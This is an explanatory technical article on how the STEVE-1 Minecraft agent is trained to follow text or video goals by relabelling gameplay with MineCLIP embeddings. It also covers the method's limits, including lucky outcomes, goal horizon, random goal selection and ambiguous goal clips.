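# Training instruction-following game agents by relabelling gameplay with video-text embeddings

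## Background: Minecraft agents, gameplay video and the missing instructions

An instruction-following game agent is a program that takes in the screen image and a written request, such as "chop a tree", and outputs the key presses and mouse movements that carry it out. The obvious way to build one is to train a model on many examples of people playing, each paired with a sentence saying what the player was trying to do. People have put hundreds of thousands of hours of gameplay on the web, but such sentences are scarce. Players seldom write down what they are about to do, and someone who adds an instruction label (a written description of the task attached to a stretch of gameplay) afterwards has to watch the recording first.

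Lifshitz, Paster and colleagues (2023), in *STEVE-1*, proposed a way around the shortage of instructions. They labelled each stretch of recorded play with a vector summarising the short video clip that followed, then trained an agent to reach the outcome a given vector represents. A small separate model converts a written instruction into such a vector. Most of the parts already existed by 2022. OpenAI had released an agent that learned to play from web video, and a group centred on Nvidia had released a model that matches Minecraft video to text. The relabelling method comes from reinforcement learning, in which agents learn by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. Researchers in that field had used it to help agents learn from failed attempts.

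### Minecraft and behaviour cloning

In Minecraft, a player explores a randomly generated world of blocks, gathers materials, crafts tools and builds whatever they like. The game has no score to maximise and no plot to finish, so a person might ask an agent to do many different things. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) gave their agent the same controls a person has. Twenty times a second, it receives the current frame, shrunk to 128 by 128 pixels, and outputs which keys to press and how far to move the mouse. To craft a tool, it has to open a menu and drag items into place with the cursor.

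With these controls, an agent is very unlikely to learn by trial and error alone. Collecting one log takes 60 attack actions in a row, even when the agent is already facing the tree. If the agent has a 50% chance of attacking at each step, the chance of 60 attacks in a row is 1 in 2<sup>60</sup>, or about one in a billion billion. When Baker and colleagues trained an agent by reinforcement learning from random starting weights, it never learned to collect logs reliably.

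Behaviour cloning avoids the problem by starting from what people do. It trains a policy, the model that chooses the next key presses and mouse movement, to predict the action a player took from what the player had seen. Write $o_1,\dots,o_t$ for the frames up to moment $t$ and $a_t$ for the player's action at that moment. Training then minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_1,\dots,o_t),$$

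where $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_1,\dots,o_t)$ is the probability that the policy, with weights $\theta$, gives to the action the player really took. The loss is small when the policy puts high probability on what players did. To play, the agent draws an action from these probabilities, receives the next frame and draws again.

The resulting clone imitates players in general. Suppose seven in ten players who reach a tree with an empty inventory chop it, and the other three walk past. A perfect clone would chop the tree seven times in ten. The formula has no input for an instruction, so nobody can tell the clone to walk past.

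### VPT: supplying the missing actions

Behaviour cloning requires a record of the player's keyboard and mouse inputs, which web videos don't include. Baker and colleagues inferred these inputs with an inverse dynamics model, which predicts the action at each moment from the frames before and after it. This is much easier than predicting what a player will do next, because it doesn't require working out the player's intentions. If the following frames show the view swinging left, the player moved the mouse left.

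To train the inverse dynamics model, they hired contractors at $20 an hour and recorded their screens, keys and mouse movements. At first the contractors played survival mode as they normally would. Later, some had ten minutes to build a basic house or twenty to obtain a diamond pickaxe. The best inverse dynamics model used 1,962 hours of these recordings. On gameplay it had not seen, it predicted 90.6% of key presses correctly and accounted for 97% of the variance in mouse movement. As few as 100 hours, costing about $2,000, would probably have been enough, because agents cloned from the model's labels hardly improved when it was trained on more.

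Searches for phrases such as "minecraft survival for beginners" found around 270,000 hours of web video. A classifier, trained on 8,800 frames that paid workers had labelled by hand, then removed other game modes and footage with logos or the player's face over the picture, leaving about 70,000 hours. The inverse dynamics model predicted an action for every frame. VPT, a model with half a billion parameters, was trained on the frames and predicted actions by behaviour cloning, which took about nine days on 720 graphics processors.

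In a new world, with no further training, VPT chops down trees, turns the logs into planks and occasionally makes a crafting table, the workbench needed for most later tools. It also swims, hunts animals, raids villages for rare items, and climbs by jumping and placing blocks under itself. This is its default behaviour when it has no goal. It plays well below the standard of the people it copies, averaging 0.19 crafting tables in an hour of play, against 5.44 for the contractors.

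Further training on narrower material improves the pretrained policy considerably. Baker and colleagues continued the behavioural cloning on roughly 3,000 hours of video from the opening minutes of new games, and the resulting model collected 4.3 times as many logs. They then applied reinforcement learning, with a hand-set reward for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe, and the agent crafted the pickaxe in 2.5% of ten-minute episodes. People given the same goal succeeded in 12%. The pretrained policy therefore has plenty of usable skill, but each new goal required another round of training, and Baker and colleagues acknowledge that "we cannot ask the model to perform specific tasks".

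Web video lacks both action labels and instruction labels, and the literature uses "unlabeled" for either absence. VPT uses an inverse dynamics model to supply the actions, but its training method doesn't add instructions. Even the contractors' recordings, which include every keystroke, lack instruction labels.

### Captions as a substitute for instructions

Baker and colleagues tried one readily available source of sentences, the players' own speech. Many people talk while they play, and sometimes they say what they intend to do, as in "let's go chop some trees". About 17,000 hours of the video came with closed captions. The team cut this video into 30-second chunks and labelled every frame in a chunk with all the captions within it, plus the line before and the line after. A language model turned this text into a vector of 4,096 numbers, which a small network fed into a VPT model of about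 220 million parameters. The team then trained the VPT model for four more passes over the captioned video.

They tested the result with seven sentences, including "I'm going to explore" and "I'm going to collect seeds", running 1,000 five-minute episodes with each. The agent travelled significantly farther from its starting point when told that it was going to explore or find water, and it collected more seeds, wood or dirt when the sentence mentioned that material.

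No sentence got the agent to gather flowers or hunt animals, which players also do early in the game, though less often. The researchers watched videos of the agent given "I'm going to make a house" and were not convinced that it built more than usual. In another test, they put the agent in front of a crafting menu with the materials it needed and named the item to make, but the sentence had no significant effect on what it made. When asked for a wooden pickaxe, an agent with the materials for a stone one, which is stronger, often made the stone one.

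Baker and colleagues attribute this to players crafting things in much the same order early in a game, which makes the next step predictable from the inventory. That seems right, and it points to a more general weakness of the method. The cloning loss encourages the model to use text only where it improves the prediction of the next action. Half a minute of chatter, spread evenly over 600 frames, will seldom add anything useful to the frames themselves. Lifshitz and colleagues later wrote that the agent tended to ignore its instruction, which slightly overstates the failure, since four averages did move in the right direction. Still, Baker and colleagues themselves judged the steering "too weak to be practically useful".

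### MineCLIP: scoring video against text

Captions turned out to be more useful for training a model that evaluates gameplay than one that plays. In *MineDojo*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2022) collected more than 730,000 narrated Minecraft videos, totalling 33 years of footage. They trained a model called MineCLIP on 640,000 pairs drawn from these videos, each a 16-second snippet and the words spoken over it. One of MineCLIP's encoders maps a sequence of 16 frames to a vector, and the other maps a sentence to a vector in the same space. Both start from CLIP, OpenAI's model for matching photographs with captions, and training adjusts only their last layers and some added parts that combine the 16 frames.

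Closeness in this space means cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

$$\mathrm{sim}(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}.$$

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, regardless of their lengths. Cosine distance is 1 minus cosine similarity.

Training uses a contrastive objective known as InfoNCE. Take a batch of $N$ pairs, with video vectors $v_1,\dots,v_N$ and text vectors $t_1,\dots,t_N$. In its standard form the loss is

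$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(v_i,t_i)/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(v_i,t_j)/\tau)},$$

and models of the CLIP family usually add the same expression with video and text swapped. The fraction is the probability of picking the right sentence for clip $i$ out of all the sentences in the batch, and the temperature $\tau$ sets how sharply that choice favours the closest one. Say there are three sentences, with similarities to the clip of 0.5 for the right one and 0.2 and 0.1 for the others, and a temperature of 0.1. The right sentence then gets a probability of about 0.94, and this clip adds only 0.07 to the sum. Had all three similarities been equal, it would have added 1.10. The loss depends on comparisons alone. A sentence has to lie closer to its own clip than to other people's clips, and how close it lies in absolute terms does not matter.

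Fan and colleagues used MineCLIP to reward an agent according to the similarity between a sentence it was given and its latest 16 frames of gameplay. On eight tasks with animals and monsters, where the agent also received a signal for actual success, the results were about as good as with hand-written rewards but varied widely by task. Agents trained with MineCLIP succeeded at hunting a cow in 83.5% of episodes, compared with 48.3% for the hand-written reward, but at shearing a sheep in only 12.1%, compared with 52.3%. The paper reports no statistically significant difference between the two methods, but a comparison over eight tasks with such varied results could hardly have detected one. The training on Minecraft video clearly mattered, because the same procedure with the original CLIP scored zero on all eight tasks.

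MineCLIP can score how well gameplay matches any sentence, but the agent had practised only its 12 training tasks. When given a new request, to hunt a pig, it succeeded in 1.3% of episodes. More reinforcement learning on that request raised the success rate to 46%. The agent therefore had to learn pig-hunting by playing, even though MineCLIP could recognise it from the start.

### Hindsight relabelling

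By then, VPT could act in Minecraft and MineCLIP could match gameplay video to text. Combining them requires examples of gameplay labelled with the goal each one served. Hindsight relabelling produces such examples from gameplay that had no goal label, by treating an outcome that a trajectory (a sequence of observations and actions) reached as if it had been the goal all along. *Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning* (Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) traces the idea to a 1993 paper by Kaelbling. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) made it popular, and compares it to a hockey player who misses to the right and notes that the shot would have gone in if the net had been further to the right.

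Hindsight Experience Replay uses a row of bits as a test case. The agent flips one bit at a time to reach a target pattern, and receives −1 for every step that does not end on the target. For example, it might start at 0000 with the target 1111, flip the first and third bits, and end the episode at 1010 with a reward of −1 for each flip. The agent can't tell from these two rewards what to do differently. But it can store the same two flips a second time with 1010 as the target and recompute the rewards, which become −1 for the first flip and 0 for the second. The agent now has a successful example of reaching 1010, and it can keep the failed attempt at 1111 as well. Changing the target afterwards is valid because the target affects which bits the agent flips but not what a flip does.

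With 40 bits there are about a trillion patterns, so an agent without relabelling will practically never hit the target by chance. A standard learning algorithm solved the task up to 13 bits on its own and up to 50 with relabelling. The bit-flipping test is still in use. Vazaios and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Hindsight Experience Replay for Search-Based Learning*, ran it with a different learning algorithm and also report that training becomes less stable when relabelled examples crowd out the original ones.

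Andrychowicz and colleagues kept the machinery of reinforcement learning, with rewards and estimates of future reward. Lynch, Khansari and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Latent Plans from Play*, dropped both and combined relabelling with behaviour cloning. Their data came from people steering a simulated robot arm at a desk with a drawer, a sliding door, a block and some buttons, with no assignment except to follow their curiosity. Such play covered 4.2 times as much of what one can do at the desk as demonstrations of 18 set tasks did in the same recording time. For training, they cut out a random window of play, took the last observation in it as the goal $s_g$, and trained the policy to reproduce every action in the window given the current state and that goal:

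$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=k}^{k+K} \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t, s_g),$$

with $K$ the length of the window. Compared with plain cloning, the one addition is $s_g$, and it costs nothing, because the recording already contains it. The goal is also certain to be reachable, since the person at the controls has just reached it.

One problem with this recipe is that different behaviours can lead to the same end. A person can place, toss or bounce a ball into a cup, and the final picture is the same each time, so the policy receives conflicting examples for one goal. Lynch and colleagues added a second model that gives the policy a summary of how to reach the goal, along with the goal itself. *PLATO* (2022), a later paper on robot play, still lists this problem as a limitation of conditioning on the goal alone.

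Ghosh and colleagues then showed that the play need not come from people. Their agent starts from scratch, tries to reach goals, mostly fails, relabels everything it did and clones itself. From a trajectory of $T$ steps they build the examples

$$\mathcal{D} = \{(s_t,\; a_t,\; g = s_{t+h},\; h) : h > 0,\; t+h \le T\},$$

which read: in state $s_t$, with $h$ steps left to reach $g$, action $a_t$ is a good one. Every pair of an earlier and a later moment gives an example, so 100 steps yield 4,950 of them.

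The action $a_t$ counts as a good one if the agent's task is to be at the goal when time runs out, with no credit for arriving early. A detour that ends at the goal is then as good a demonstration as a direct route. Ghosh and colleagues also prove that cloning relabelled data yields the best goal-reaching policy without further interaction with the environment, provided that the environment is deterministic and the data include every possible action with some frequency. Minecraft gameplay meets neither condition well. Animals wander at random, players leave most possible actions untried, and relabelling gives lucky outcomes the same label as intended ones.

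In both of these methods the goal is a state of the world, so Lynch and colleagues need the user to supply a camera image of the desk as it should look. Lifshitz and colleagues instead use a MineCLIP vector as the goal. This goal embedding specifies what the policy should bring about, and because MineCLIP places sentences and clips in the same space, it makes it possible to instruct the policy in text. Each training sequence contains several such goals in turn, a variant they call packed hindsight relabelling. During play, a small model called the prior converts a sentence's vector into one that resembles a clip's vector, and an adjustment called guidance pushes the agent's choices away from its default behaviour.

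### The test protocol

Lifshitz and colleagues tested their agent on 11 short tasks, such as chopping a tree, collecting seeds, swimming and looking at the sky. Each condition (one sentence or one goal clip) gets 10 episodes of 3,000 steps, or 2.5 minutes of play, always in the same 10 worlds. The researchers used the game's internal state to record the largest number of logs, seeds and dirt blocks in the inventory at any moment, and the farthest horizontal distance from the starting point. The inventory figure is a lower bound on what the agent gathered, because the agent can place or use up a block before picking up the next. As a baseline, they ran 110 episodes of the early-game VPT model with no goal. They took the numbers for text-conditioned VPT from Baker and colleagues, who ran 1,000 episodes per sentence. Those episodes were twice as long, which if anything favours VPT. Averages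 over 10 episodes are rough, so small differences between conditions deserve little weight. For tasks that don't show up in the inventory, the measure is the smallest cosine distance between the goal embedding and any moment of the episode. Because MineCLIP is then used both to set the goal and to score the result, the researchers also watched the videos made with goal clips and judged success by eye.

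## Using a future video clip as the training goal

To train a policy that follows goals, Lifshitz and colleagues need a goal for every moment of recorded play. They use what the player's screen showed a few seconds later. The recorded actions therefore always lead to the goal, whatever the player was trying to do.

### Cutting gameplay into goals

The training data come to 54 million frames, about a month of continuous play. About 39 million are recordings of the contractors OpenAI hired for VPT, split equally between building a house from scratch, building one from random starting materials, and trying to obtain a diamond pickaxe. Lifshitz and colleagues generated the other 15 million frames by letting VPT models play. They wanted the agent's behaviour to change suddenly, so they used two models in each episode. Each step had a 1 in 1,000 chance of switching models and a 1 in 750 chance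 of turning the agent by a random angle.

Packed hindsight relabelling turns this play into training sequences in three steps:

1. Take 640 consecutive steps (32 seconds) from an episode.
2. From the first step, move forward by a random gap, drawn uniformly from 15 to 200 steps, and mark a switch there. Repeat from the new position until the end of the sequence.
3. Compute the MineCLIP vector of the 16 frames that end at each switch, and give that vector as the goal to every step since the previous switch.

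Suppose a player walks up to a tree, knocks a log loose around step 150, wanders off and starts to dig. The random gaps happen to put switches at steps 90, 250, 310, 480 and 640. The sequence then has five goals:

| Steps | Length of gap | Frames in the goal clip | What the clip shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–90 | 90 | 75–90 | reaching the trunk and starting to hit it |
| 91–250 | 160 | 235–250 | walking across grass |
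| 251–310 | 60 | 295–310 | looking down at the ground |
| 311–480 | 170 | 465–480 | digging |
| 481–640 | 160 | 625–640 | standing in a hole |

At step 40, the player is still walking towards the tree, and the policy has to predict the player's next action from the frames so far and a vector for hitting a tree trunk. From step 91, the vector is for walking across grass, even though the player spends the next three seconds chopping.

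Ordinary hindsight relabelling gives each sequence a single goal. Using several goals in one sequence trains the policy to switch goals while earlier frames are still in its memory, as it must when a user changes the instruction mid-game. The gaps between goals vary in length because some goals take longer to reach than others.

The average gap is 107.5 steps, so a sequence holds about six goals. The goal clip ends, on average, 67 steps after the current step, or a little over three seconds. This is more than half the average gap because long gaps contain more steps than short ones. About one step in seven falls inside its own goal clip, since the clip covers the last 16 steps of the gap.

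In the tests, the agent keeps one goal for a whole episode of 3,000 steps, 15 times the longest it kept a goal in training. During training, the goal always changed as soon as the player reached it. Continuing makes sense if the instruction is to chop trees or collect dirt, but the agent has had no practice at recognising that a task is finished and stopping.

### Feeding the goal to the policy

VPT processes each frame in two stages. An image network, called a ResNet, reduces the frame $o_t$ to a list of numbers $x_t$. A transformer, a network that can look back over a sequence of earlier inputs, then predicts the action from the lists for the recent frames. Lifshitz and colleagues add the goal between the two stages:

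$$x_t = \mathrm{ResNet}_\theta(o_t), \qquad x_t' = x_t + W_\theta z_t + b_\theta, \qquad (x_1',\dots,x_t') \;\to\; a_t.$$

Here $z_t$ is the goal embedding for step $t$, and the model learns the matrix $W_\theta$ and the vector $b_\theta$ during training. The goal adds the same vector to each frame's features throughout a gap, whatever is on the screen. The transformer has to combine the goal with the current frame to choose an action. For example, if the goal is to hit a trunk and the tree is on the left, the agent should turn left.

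The rest of the network is VPT's own, in a version with 248 million parameters. Training continues from VPT's weights with this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_\theta(a_t \mid o_1,\dots,o_t,\, z_1,\dots,z_t)\big].$$

This is the cloning loss with goals added to the inputs. In a tenth of cases the policy gets no goal, which makes guidance possible later. Training ran for 160 million frames, just under three passes through the data. The policy never plays the game during this training, and the loss doesn't measure whether it would reach the goal.

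### What the policy learns

With unlimited data and a network flexible enough to fit them, the policy that minimises this loss reproduces the frequencies in the data. Write $h$ for the history, $a$ for the next action and $z$ for the later clip. By Bayes' rule,

$$p(a \mid h, z) = p(a \mid h)\,\frac{p(z \mid h, a)}{p(z \mid h)}.$$

The first factor, $p(a \mid h)$, is how often players take this action after this history, which is what plain cloning learns. The fraction compares how often the clip follows when they take the action with how often it follows overall. (The history includes earlier goals, but these add little, since they describe clips that have already been on the screen.)

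In the background section's example, seven in ten players chop a tree when they reach it. Suppose a clip of a log popping loose soon follows for 60% of those who chop and 2% of those who walk past. Given that clip as the goal, the policy chops with probability 0.42/(0.42 + 0.006), or about 99%. Suppose also that a clip of open grassland follows for 5% of those who chop and 80% of those who walk past. Given that goal, the policy walks past 87% of the time. The policy learns both behaviours from the same unlabelled recordings.

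In *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022) derive this identity for relabelled cloning in general. They note that $p(z \mid h, a)$ plays the role of a Q-value, which in reinforcement learning is the expected future reward after an action, here with reward for reaching $z$. They also prove that the reweighted policy reaches $z$ at least as well as the unweighted behaviour it came from.

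Still, the policy only reweights the players' actions towards the goal and doesn't search for the best one. Suppose one player in a thousand uses a trick that always produces the clip, while everyone else gets the clip 1% of the time. The policy will use the trick in only 9% of cases. It will never use a trick that no player tried. If an action doesn't change the chance of getting the clip, the fraction equals 1 and the policy takes that action as often as the players did.

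### From "came before" to "how to get it"

Relabelling treats an action that preceded an outcome as an example of how to obtain it. Written out, the argument has four premises:

1. After history $h$, a player took action $a$, and clip $z$ followed.
2. Over all the recordings, $z$ follows $h$ more often when players take $a$ than when they do something else.
3. The game would respond to the agent as it responded to those players.
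4. Clip $z$ captures what a user who gives it as a goal wants, including what must not happen on the way.

The conclusion is that an agent asked for $z$ after $h$ should take $a$.

In the recording, the clip always follows the action. A single recording can't establish that the action made the clip more likely, but the loss averages over many recordings, and the identity implies that the policy favours an action only to the extent that it raises the clip's probability. The size of that increase depends on how far in the future the clip is. Whether the game would respond in the same way again depends on luck and hidden information. The last premise depends on which clips become goals and what a clip leaves out.

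In a deterministic game, an agent that drew each action from $p(a \mid h, z)$ would replay the recorded routes that ended in $z$, in the same proportions, so it would always reach $z$. In Minecraft, random events can take the agent off the recorded route, so it may not reach $z$.

### Lucky outcomes

Suppose players near a lava lake have two ways to reach a diamond and use them equally often. The risky way succeeds 50% of the time and otherwise kills the player. The safe way succeeds 40% of the time and otherwise leaves the player unharmed. Of 100 players, 25 get the diamond the risky way and 20 the safe way. Relabelling attaches the diamond goal to these 45 attempts and other goals to the rest. Since 25 of the 45 are risky, the policy takes the risky way about 56% of the time when given the diamond goal.

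If the user cares only about the diamond, the policy should always take the risky way, which succeeds 50% of the time. Because it takes that way only 56% of the time, it succeeds in 45.6% of attempts, hardly better than the players' 45%. If the user also minds dying, and we count a diamond as +1 and a death as −1, the safe way is worth 0.4 on average and the risky way 0, so the policy should always take the safe way. By this measure the players average 0.20 and the policy 0.18, so training on the players' successes has made the average slightly worse.

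Relabelling takes into account how often an approach fails. If the risky way succeeded only 10% of the time, the policy would choose it 20% of the time. But relabelling doesn't take into account how bad a failure is.

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) makes the objection against agents trained to achieve a requested total reward. (Keiran Paster was later joint first author of the STEVE-1 paper.) In its simplest example, the recorded player picks among three actions at random. The first always gives a reward of 1. The second is a gamble that gives 1 half the time but averages −2.5 overall, and the third never gives exactly 1. An agent trained on these recordings and asked for a reward of 1 gambles a third of the time and averages −0.17. More data would not help, because a third of the recordings that earned 1 involved the gamble.

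Their main theorem states when such an agent can reach a goal every time. With $s_0, a_0, s_1, \dots$ for the states and actions along the way, the condition is

$$p(s_t \mid s_0, a_0, \dots, a_{t-1}) = p(s_t \mid s_0, a_0, \dots, a_{t-1}, z).$$

In words, learning that a recording ended in $z$ must reveal nothing about how the world responded to the actions in it. The diamond fails this condition because knowing that the player got it reveals that the risky attempt succeeded. Paster and colleagues identify final states as goals that often fail it, and a clip from the end of a gap is very close to a final state.

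Information hidden from the policy has the same effect as chance. A player who digs straight down to a diamond may have seen it from a cave several minutes earlier. If the policy's input doesn't include frames from that far back, the policy learns only that digging down at such a place led to a diamond, and it will dig in places where there is none.

The theorem sets a demanding standard, though. Failing the condition shows that the policy's actions can be wrong however much data it has, but it doesn't show that another method would do better, since no policy could get the diamond every time when the better way works half the time.

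#### Proposed remedies

Paster and colleagues propose sorting the recordings by what the player did rather than how it turned out. They train a network to assign each recording to a group, rewarding groups that help predict the player's actions and penalising groups that help predict the world's responses. The policy then learns to aim for a group's average reward instead of the reward of a single recording. In the lava example, the groups would ideally be "risky" and "safe", with averages of 0.5 and 0.4, or 0 and 0.4 if deaths count. In a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, where the goal is to build a 128 tile, this method raised the best success rate from 57% to 81%.

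The remedy doesn't carry over easily to STEVE-1. Rewards can be averaged meaningfully, but averaging a clip of a diamond with a clip of a death screen gives a result that represents neither. Paster and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test visual goals, for which the mean may be a poor choice. Their method also needs a reasonably accurate model of how the world responds, which is hard to get for Minecraft.

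A more recent analysis puts the objection in proportion. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, studies policies that imitate only the recordings that ended in success. He proves that, if the imitation is exact, the new policy's success rate is never lower than the old one's, even when luck plays a part. For a single decision, the size of the gain is

$$\frac{\text{gain in success rate}}{\text{old success rate}} = \left(\frac{\text{spread of success rates across actions}}{\text{old success rate}}\right)^2,$$

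where the spread is the standard deviation, with each action weighted by how often players take it. Over a series of decisions the gain is at least this large. In the lava example the spread is 0.05 and the old rate 0.45, which gives a relative gain of 1.2% and takes the success rate from 45% to 45.6%. The policy copies what lucky players did but, as Russo puts it, "cannot re-create the luck". The usual result is too little improvement. Real harm comes from a definition of success that differs from what the user wants, as when the diamond counts and the death doesn't.

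Repeating the training would fix the weak improvement. *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (Brun and Sun, 2026) proves that if the policy plays again after each round and then imitates its new successes, it converges to the best policy available among the actions in the original data. After ten rounds, the lava policy would take the risky way 90% of the time, which suits a user who cares only about diamonds but not one who also minds dying. STEVE-1 trains for a single round on a fixed set of recordings, so it stays close to the players' habits.

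Luck probably matters little for the tasks in Lifshitz and colleagues' tests. A block of dirt breaks whenever the agent hits it for long enough. Tall grass yields seeds only some of the time, but all the usual ways of collecting seeds involve breaking grass, so luck doesn't favour one over another. Luck becomes a problem when a gamble competes with a dependable method, which is more likely in fighting or deep mining than in 2.5 minutes of chopping and digging. The tests also wouldn't measure some of the harm, because the inventory score is the highest count in the episode, so an agent that collects its logs and then dies keeps its score.

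### How far ahead the goal lies

Lifshitz and colleagues trained four versions of the policy with maximum gaps of 100, 200, 300 and 400 steps and a minimum of 15. They trained each version on 160 million frames and tuned its guidance strength separately. Performance was best with a maximum gap of around 200 steps and declined with longer gaps. On average, an action in these versions comes 34, 67, 100 and 134 steps, respectively, before the end of its goal clip.

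They attribute the decline to noise, because actions have less to do with a goal that is further away. When a player stands at a tree, pressing the attack button now has a large effect on whether a clip two seconds later shows a damaged trunk, but almost no effect on whether a clip 20 seconds later shows a sheep. For the distant clip, $p(z \mid h, a)$ is nearly equal to $p(z \mid h)$, so by the Bayes identity the right prediction is close to the default behaviour. Players' actions remain just as variable, however, so the policy needs many more examples to detect the small effect that is left.

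Russo's formula leads to the same conclusion. The gain depends on the square of the spread, so halving an action's influence on the outcome cuts the gain to a quarter. An agent that acts 20 times a second is likely to gain little, because a single action seldom affects the outcome much. Russo suggests that grouping actions into longer units might increase their influence, but leaves this to future work.

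Gaps can also be too short. Knocking one log loose takes 60 attack steps, plus the walk to the tree. With a maximum gap of 100 steps, the average is 57.5, so most goals come too soon for a player to walk to a tree and finish chopping. This may be why a maximum of 100 did worse than 200, although the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

The ablation measured only short tasks, so it doesn't show that 200 steps is best in general. Lifshitz and colleagues suspect that longer gaps would improve performance on longer tasks and hurt it on short ones. The policy has never trained towards a goal more than ten seconds away, so it has to complete longer tasks as a series of short ones, if it can complete them at all.

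### Which moments become goals

The goal switches at random points, regardless of what the player is doing. In the worked example, the most important event is the log coming loose around step 150, but none of the five goal clips includes it. The chopping that leads up to it is labelled with a clip of the player walking across grass. Another pass through the data will switch goals at different points, but in any one pass a given moment has only about a one in seven chance of appearing in a goal clip.

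Lifshitz and colleagues chose random moments for simplicity and to get a "diverse and unbiased coverage" of the goals within reach. Random sampling selects activities in proportion to the time they take, regardless of their importance. Players spend much of a game walking and looking around, so many of the goals show them doing that. Few goals show a player crafting a tool, because it takes only a few seconds, even though it may be the purpose of several minutes' work.

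Odd labels can still be accurate. Some players who chop a tree do walk across grass afterwards, and the identity weights this correctly. But random selection makes training less efficient, because the policy trains much of the time on real but weak links and sees fewer examples of strong ones.

Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Open-World Skill Discovery from Unsegmented Demonstrations*, tested how much improving the selection would help. They ran VPT over the recordings without a goal and compared its predictions with the player's actions. While a player keeps chopping, the next action is easy to predict. When the player leaves the tree for a sheep, the prediction error jumps. Deng and colleagues cut the recording wherever the error rose far enough above its average since the last cut. They also cut at events the game recorded, such as a player mining the last of several logs in a row,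 because some changes of activity, including crafting, don't cause a jump.

They then retrained STEVE-1 on these segments, keeping its minimum and maximum segment lengths and most of its other settings. They report an average improvement of 52.1% on 12 Minecraft tasks. This figure averages relative gains, which are inflated when the starting values are small, and it leaves out two tasks on which the original agent scored 0% and 1%. The plain average success rate over all 12 tasks rose from 41% to 54%. Three tasks account for most of the increase, rising from 33% to 77%, from 19% to 43% and from 19% to 48%. Five others changed by less than five percentage points, including two that did not change at all.

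This is good evidence that random cuts waste training data. But part of the gain may come from the event log, since a record that the player has just mined an oak log is close to an instruction label. Web video has no such log, but Deng and colleagues report that their method also works without one.

Better cuts still don't recover what the player was trying to do, and Eysenbach and colleagues show that losing this information can make policies worse. They split relabelled cloning into two steps. The first averages the behaviour of everyone who passed through a situation, whatever their goal, and the second reweights that average towards the requested goal. The reweighting always helps, but it doesn't always make up for the harm done by the averaging. In an example with two goals that call for different actions, the final policies scored about 13% worse than the policies that produced the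 data. In another example, with three goals, repeating the procedure led to the best policy for one goal but left the policies for the other two worse than at the start. Brun and Sun's proof of convergence doesn't contradict this, because it concerns a single objective.

The averaging is most harmful when different goals lead players through the same places and one goal dominates the data. Both conditions hold to some degree in STEVE-1's recordings. Players who want a house and players who want a pickaxe all begin by gathering wood, and two thirds of the contractor play is house building. Eysenbach and colleagues correct for the averaging by dividing the goal-directed policy by the average one, then using the ratio to reweight the policy that collected the data for that goal. The median gain was only 3% on a standard set of goal-reaching tasks, but when they skewed the tasks it rose to 149%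 for lopsided actions and 62% for lopsided goals. The full correction requires knowing which goal the original player was pursuing, and random relabelling discards what little is known about the contractors' assignments. However, STEVE-1's guidance uses the same kind of ratio during play.

Relabelling also leaves most of what a recording could teach unused. Each action in STEVE-1's data is paired with one goal per training pass, or about three goals in total. In *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once*, Matthews, Jackson and colleagues (2026) argue that the same walk can be a success for one destination, a near miss for another and a failure for a third, and that an agent should learn from all of them. Their network estimates the value of every action for every goal at once. With 512 goals in Craftax, a procedurally generated survival game, this was only 34% slower than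 learning about one goal at a time, and 264 times faster than relabelling the data once per goal. The network beat the usual methods on the full list of goals but did worse on some easy ones. The researchers fixed this by using it to teach a second network that receives the goal as an input.

Their approach requires a fixed list of goals and an automatic check for each. STEVE-1 uses neither, so it can take any clip as a goal. Matthews and colleagues avoid using target states as goals in Craftax because every episode takes place in a new world and the agent never sees the same view twice. Minecraft worlds are just as varied, and a clip from one can serve as a goal in another only because MineCLIP maps clips of similar activity to nearby vectors. The policy can therefore aim to chop a tree without having to find the same tree.

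## What a short clip tells the agent to do

Suppose a user gives STEVE-1 a 16-frame (0.8-second) goal clip of a player punching a cow. It shows the cow's side, a fist swinging in from the corner of the screen, some grass and a strip of sky. The user wants the agent to hit a cow, and any cow will do. But the clip could also mean that the agent should hit this particular cow, hit the nearest animal, kill the cow, swing its arm, or make the screen look like this again.

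The policy can learn to distinguish two readings of a clip only if some recorded players in its training data were in situations where the readings require different actions. The table compares each alternative reading with "hit a cow".

| Reading | Where it differs from "hit a cow" | Do the recordings separate the two? |
|---|---|---|
| Hit this cow | Several cows are nearby | Hardly, because one cow looks like another |
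| Hit the nearest animal | A sheep is closer than the cow | Only if a player walked past a nearer animal to reach a cow |
| Kill the cow | The first punch has landed | No, because the goal changes as soon as the clip ends |
| Swing the arm | No cow is within reach | Yes, because players also swing at trees and dirt, and those clips look different |
| Reproduce this view | The available cow stands in different surroundings | Never |

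The last row follows from hindsight relabelling. Every training goal is a clip of what the player saw within the next ten seconds, in the same world. A policy that acted to make its screen look more like the goal clip would therefore be consistent with every training example, and more recordings of the same kind wouldn't change that.

The recordings can in principle rule out "hit the nearest animal", but the cloning loss penalises that policy only slightly. Suppose that in 95 of 100 cow-punching recordings the cow was also the nearest animal. A policy that ignores the species can assign 95% probability to the nearest animal when the player chooses a direction, which adds about 0.2 on average to its loss. After that, the frames show where the player is heading, so the policy no longer needs the species to predict the player's actions. Spread over an average gap of 107.5 steps, this is less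 than 0.002 per step.

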